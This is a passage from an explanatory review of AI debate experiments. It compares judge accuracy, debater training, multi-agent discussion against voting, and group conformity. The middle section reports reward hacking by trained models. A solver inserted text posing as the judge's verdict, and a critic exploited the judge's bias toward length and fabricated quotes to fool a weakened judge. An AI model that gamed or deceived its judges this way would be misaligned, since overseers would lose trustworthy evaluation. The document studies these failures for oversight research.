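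Combining judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

Language models gave mixed results as judges of the same debates:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
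| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Claude's decline could be due to chance, but the other two changes are unlikely to be. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models had already seen many of the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. That may explain small gains, but not Gemma's large loss. Gemma is a small model and probably could not assess arguments written by a much stronger one. Hearing both sides can make a judge less accurate if it cannot tell which side has the better case.

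### Debaters trained to win

In most of these experiments, researchers only instructed the models to argue. The original proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts, which could teach them either to find better evidence or to exploit the judge.

Khan and colleagues approximated training by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would find most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debating instructions over 15 generations, selecting them only for winning, and judge accuracy also rose.

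In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. One copy of the model, called Alice, solved competition-style mathematics problems. Another, called Bob, criticised Alice's solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In the baseline, the weaker model judged Alice's solutions without Bob's criticism.

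Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained text made to look as if it came from the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

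But Bob could manipulate the judge too. In early trials, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words, and they think debaters will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely did so.

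The judge's ability also mattered. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob regularly made up quotes from Alice's solution and easily fooled it. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful during training, when a critic has learned to bluff, than they were in Elasky and colleagues' tests of untrained debaters.

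### Models that discuss without a judge

In another method, usually called multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. There are no assigned sides and no judge. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the final answer.

The vote could account for any improvement by itself, since a group is often more accurate than its members. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by comparing a vote after discussion with a vote on the first answers. They used five copies of a model and seven sets of questions, with these average results:

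| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Discussion lowered accuracy most when copies of Qwen did arithmetic. One copy got 81% of the problems right, and a vote among five got 99%, because the copies rarely made the same mistake. After two rounds of discussion, the vote got only 76% right. Discussion makes the copies' answers more alike, and if all five always agree, their vote is no more accurate than any one of them.

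Choi and colleagues model this by assuming that each agent counts the answers it reads and shifts its beliefs towards them. They prove that if an agent's peers are on average as likely as it is to give the right answer, its expected belief in that answer stays the same from one round to the next. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Some agents correct their mistakes and others abandon right answers, but on average these changes cancel out.

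The proof shows that discussion won't help agents who treat each other's messages as votes. It leaves out the content of the arguments, so it does not show that reasons are useless. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the possibility that criticism moves agents towards the truth. Accuracy can then rise, but by less each round, while the answers become more alike and the vote becomes less useful. This would explain why discussion often helps at first and then does harm.

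Agents do reach right answers during these discussions. When Choi and colleagues made each agent keep any right answer it reached, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Nobody could use this method in practice, since it requires knowing the answers in advance. The practical alternatives they tested, which encouraged agents to follow the majority, improved discussion but did not beat a simple vote on average.

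Later comparisons mostly agree that discussion adds little to a vote:

- *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) gave small models the same budget for discussion as for nine independent answers. Discussion beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three of four tasks, but it never beat a vote among the nine answers and lost to it by 2.3 points on commonsense questions.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.
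- *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that the best way to reach a decision depends on the task. Consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, and voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks.

Many of these models are small or old, and stronger ones may make better use of each other's reasons.

### When a group abandons the right answer

Carro and colleagues studied how groups of judges influence each other after a debate. They instructed some models to start with a true belief about the subject and others with a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the accuracy of panels with a well-informed majority fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

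In panels of seven that did not have to agree, the results depended on whether the members were all copies of the same model:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| A mixture of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, though perhaps by chance. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. But *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also reports an advantage for mixed teams, which overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

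Discussion is unlikely to correct a mistake that a group shares unless someone starts with a different view and the others respond to that person's reasons. Otherwise, the group may agree only because most of its members held the same view at the start.

### Whether argument favours truth or skill

The best argument that debate favours truth is that the evidence supports the honest debater, while a liar has to explain it away without contradicting any of it. If both debaters become more skilful, the honest one should therefore gain more. Khan and colleagues found this, and human debaters, who were more skilful than GPT-4, also led judges to the truth more often. Persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy, where nobody argues the other side, so the benefit seems to come from having an opponent.

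*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue better for positions they already favour. This gives sincere debaters an advantage, but it makes the correct side more likely to win only when their beliefs are true.

The best argument that debate favours skill is that being right is not enough to persuade a judge. The honest debater has to find the decisive point, and the judge has to recognise it. Even a very skilful honest debater may lose if the flaw in the opponent's argument is hard enough to find. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the debater Bob on known answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made only slow progress when he had to convince the judge of the truth. PERSUASIO's two rankings also show that the most persuasive debaters do not always win under formal rules.

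Both arguments have experimental support, and much depends on whether anything checks what the debaters say. In the reading experiments, software verified every quote, so a liar could not invent evidence. In the mathematics experiment with the weakened judge, Bob could make up quotes and still win. It also matters whether the debaters are equally skilled. Training can match their skill by having a model debate a copy of itself, but nothing does so when a buyer argues with a professional salesperson.

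Checking a quote also shows only that the source contains it. Paul can quote the garage's report accurately, and Olga can confirm the quote, even though his airbag is still broken.
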